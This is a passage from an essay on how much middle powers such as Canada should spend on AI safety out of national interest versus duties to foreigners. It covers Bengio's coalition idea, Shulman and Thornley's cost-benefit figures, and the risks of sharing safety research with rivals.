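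Some of what Leicht advises would also protect foreigners. If Canada pays for a tool that keeps attackers out of hospital computers, Kenyan hospitals can use it too. Teaching Canadian civil servants to work with AI does much less for Kenya. A government that followed Leicht's advice would meet part of a duty to people abroad without aiming to, but it would probably neglect research whose benefits are spread across the world.

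Leicht also acknowledges that some safety advocates consider preventing extinction the most important national interest of any small country. He replies that nobody has had much success promoting this idea. That is a good reason for a campaigner to talk about something else, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong about Canada's interests.

In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht goes further and proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. Reed reports that Leicht thinks this probably won't happen. If it did, the countries involved would take on the stricter duties of hosts.

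### The case for a middle-power safety coalition

Yoshua Bengio thinks middle powers should cooperate on safety for their own sake as well as the world's. He warns in an interview with Hampson (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that Canada will otherwise depend entirely on the goodwill of the United States and China. His "Plan B" is to work with other democracies that share Canada's concerns. He also thinks the most ethical way to build AI is for several countries to develop it together as a global public good, and he says LawZero has been negotiating with other governments.

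Policy advisers discussed such a coalition at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Bengio told them by video that countries like Canada could lose a lot if others used AI unsafely or used it to dominate them economically. Other speakers, anonymous under the meeting's rules, thought middle powers could create an authority over AI companies that was separate from both superpowers.

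One adviser said that if the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, because Canada doesn't have the chips to make such a demand alone. Another participant had met people working on frontier models in California who distrusted the American government and so wanted middle powers to act. This second-hand account from an unnamed source doesn't show how many employees agree or what their companies would accept.

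Canada itself may prefer an American-led arrangement. BetaKit reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for one at that week's G7 summit, and that Carney reportedly agreed the United States could lead. Such a coalition might give its members better access to models, but it would protect them less against American mistakes.

There is also an openly self-interested case for middle powers to influence how others build AI. Under a plan published by the research group Forethought, they would keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI advances rapidly. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligent system refuses to help the United States or China crush them. A country could pursue this plan without caring about anyone abroad, but it would still need some of the same research on controlling AI that a generous country would fund.

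### How much safety would self-interest buy?

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to make decisions about roads and pollution, and the same method can show how much spending on preventing catastrophes national interest alone would justify. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined chance at about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

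They propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on defences against pandemics, and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. They think the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
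2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package is therefore worth buying even if we give no weight to foreigners. The benefit to Americans alive today, about $517 billion, would be enough to justify the cost.

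The reduction in risk is the least certain number. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. That is a judgement, and under their cautious assumptions the package is not worthwhile if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. But they think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that estimate, a more typical value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

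These calculations cover the whole package, so they don't show that the AI part is worth its cost on its own. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would be worth it for Americans alone if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

### The same calculation for ten million people

In a country of ten million people that is as rich as the United States, the same package would save about 5,500 citizens on average. That benefit is worth just under $20 billion today, so it would not justify spending $400 billion. The $10 billion for AI would be worth spending on its own only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 2,000.

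The precautions are as good as before, but most of the people they protect now live abroad. If everyone is equally exposed and every life has the same value, a government that cares only about its own citizens will stop spending when

(n / N) × b = 1

where n is the country's population, N is the world's, and b is the benefit to the world from the last dollar. With a world population of nine billion, the small country stops while its last dollar still brings the world $900 of benefit. The United States stops at about $27. A government that counted everyone equally would continue until b was $1.

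Suppose each of four safety projects costs $100 million. The last column of the table shows how much a foreigner's life must count, compared with a citizen's, before the small country should pay for the project alone:

| Risk of catastrophe removed | Worth to Americans | Worth to the small country's citizens | Weight a foreigner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $6.5 billion | $200 million | 0% |
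| 1 in 1 million | $650 million | $20 million | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | $65 million | $2 million | 6% |
| 1 in 100 million | $6.5 million | $0.2 million | 56% |

Out of self-interest, the small country would pay for the project in the top row but reject the one in the second row. The second project saves 5,000 lives on average, but only five or six of the people saved would be the country's own citizens. A moral duty to foreigners can change that decision, even if the government gives their lives very little weight. A minister who thought one citizen mattered as much as a hundred foreigners should still support the second project, and one who thought a citizen mattered as much as three foreigners should also support the third.

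People who give foreigners substantial weight disagree only about the project in the bottom row. So as long as foreigners count for something, most of the philosophical dispute about how much to favor compatriots is irrelevant to the best safety projects. It matters more for projects that do little good per dollar, and for choosing between AI safety and other kinds of aid. The table doesn't show which row a real project belongs in, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of something that has never happened.

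Canada has about 41 million people, so its own interest justifies more spending. On these assumptions, its C$150 million for LawZero would be worth spending for Canadians alone if the research lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 750,000. A much smaller reduction would be enough if Canada gave any serious weight to people abroad.

Cooperation can also narrow the gap between what is best for one country and what is best for the world. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion programme with the same effect as their package would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the cost. Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Japan together have more people than the United States, so if they acted as one country, their common interest would justify at least as much spending as America's does. This supports Bengio's coalition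 on grounds that Leicht could accept, although each member would still be tempted to let the other four pay.

The United States would gain so much from its own spending that the case for it depends less on a duty towards foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think the country is seriously underspending even if only its national interest counts. They blame this partly on the difficulty of imagining a global catastrophe, and partly on politicians' lack of incentives to prevent one. An American president who wanted only to protect Americans should therefore spend much more on these dangers. But a government guided only by national interest can also choose the wrong kind of spending. If a developer's model threatens only foreign hospitals, making it safer may bring Americans almost no benefit, so the case for doing so has to rest on the duty not to harm.

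### What if citizens care about foreigners?

A government's citizens may want it to help people elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein to include citizens' moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis, measured by what citizens would pay to uphold them. The US Justice Department did something similar when it assessed a rule on access to buildings. It considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do.

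If each person in a country of ten million were willing to give $10 a year to protect people abroad from AI, the government could spend $100 million a year on this and still serve its voters, because it would be spending their money as they wished.

This answers the complaint that foreign spending is undemocratic, but it makes the amount depend on how generous voters are. If voters would pay nothing to help foreigners, cost-benefit analysis gives foreigners no weight. A duty would still exist, just as a client who doesn't want to pay a debt still owes it. Politicians who believe in the duty would have to persuade voters, since a democratic government can't keep up a policy for long against most citizens' wishes.

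### Would shared research help rivals?

A government may also worry that the research it shares will strengthen a competitor. On the commercial side, Leicht writes that no middle power "wants to bankroll tech that lets US AI development speed ahead". Military planners have a more serious worry, because a method that stops AI agents from disobeying instructions could let a hostile army trust them with more of its weapons.

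The obvious reply is that a rival's accident can kill a government's own citizens too. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, hoping it would protect its own weapons similarly. A Soviet bomb that went off by mistake could have started a war, so better Soviet locks made Americans safer.

The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while a method for controlling AI may make a model more useful. The method may also make a rival bolder. Suppose a shared method halves the chance that each new model causes a disaster, and the rival responds by releasing twice as many. The total risk stays about the same, and the rival has more models. A government that expected this would have a good reason to keep the method to itself, and putting its own citizens first would strengthen that reason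 if the rival threatened them.

How much this matters depends on which country is sharing. The United States has a lead to protect, so it can reasonably withhold methods that would mainly help China's armed forces. Finland has no frontier models and no lead, but it relies on allies that have both, so it should consult them before publishing something with a clear military use. It would be strange, though, for Finland to avoid safety research altogether because American companies might profit from it, since Finns are exposed to whatever those companies build.

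The worry also applies much more to some kinds of work than to others. A warning that a certain model helps people make viruses gives a rival's engineers very little, and it may prevent an outbreak that would reach Helsinki. The worry applies even less to research on verifying what a data centre is doing, because an agreement between the United States and China needs methods that both of them understand and trust.
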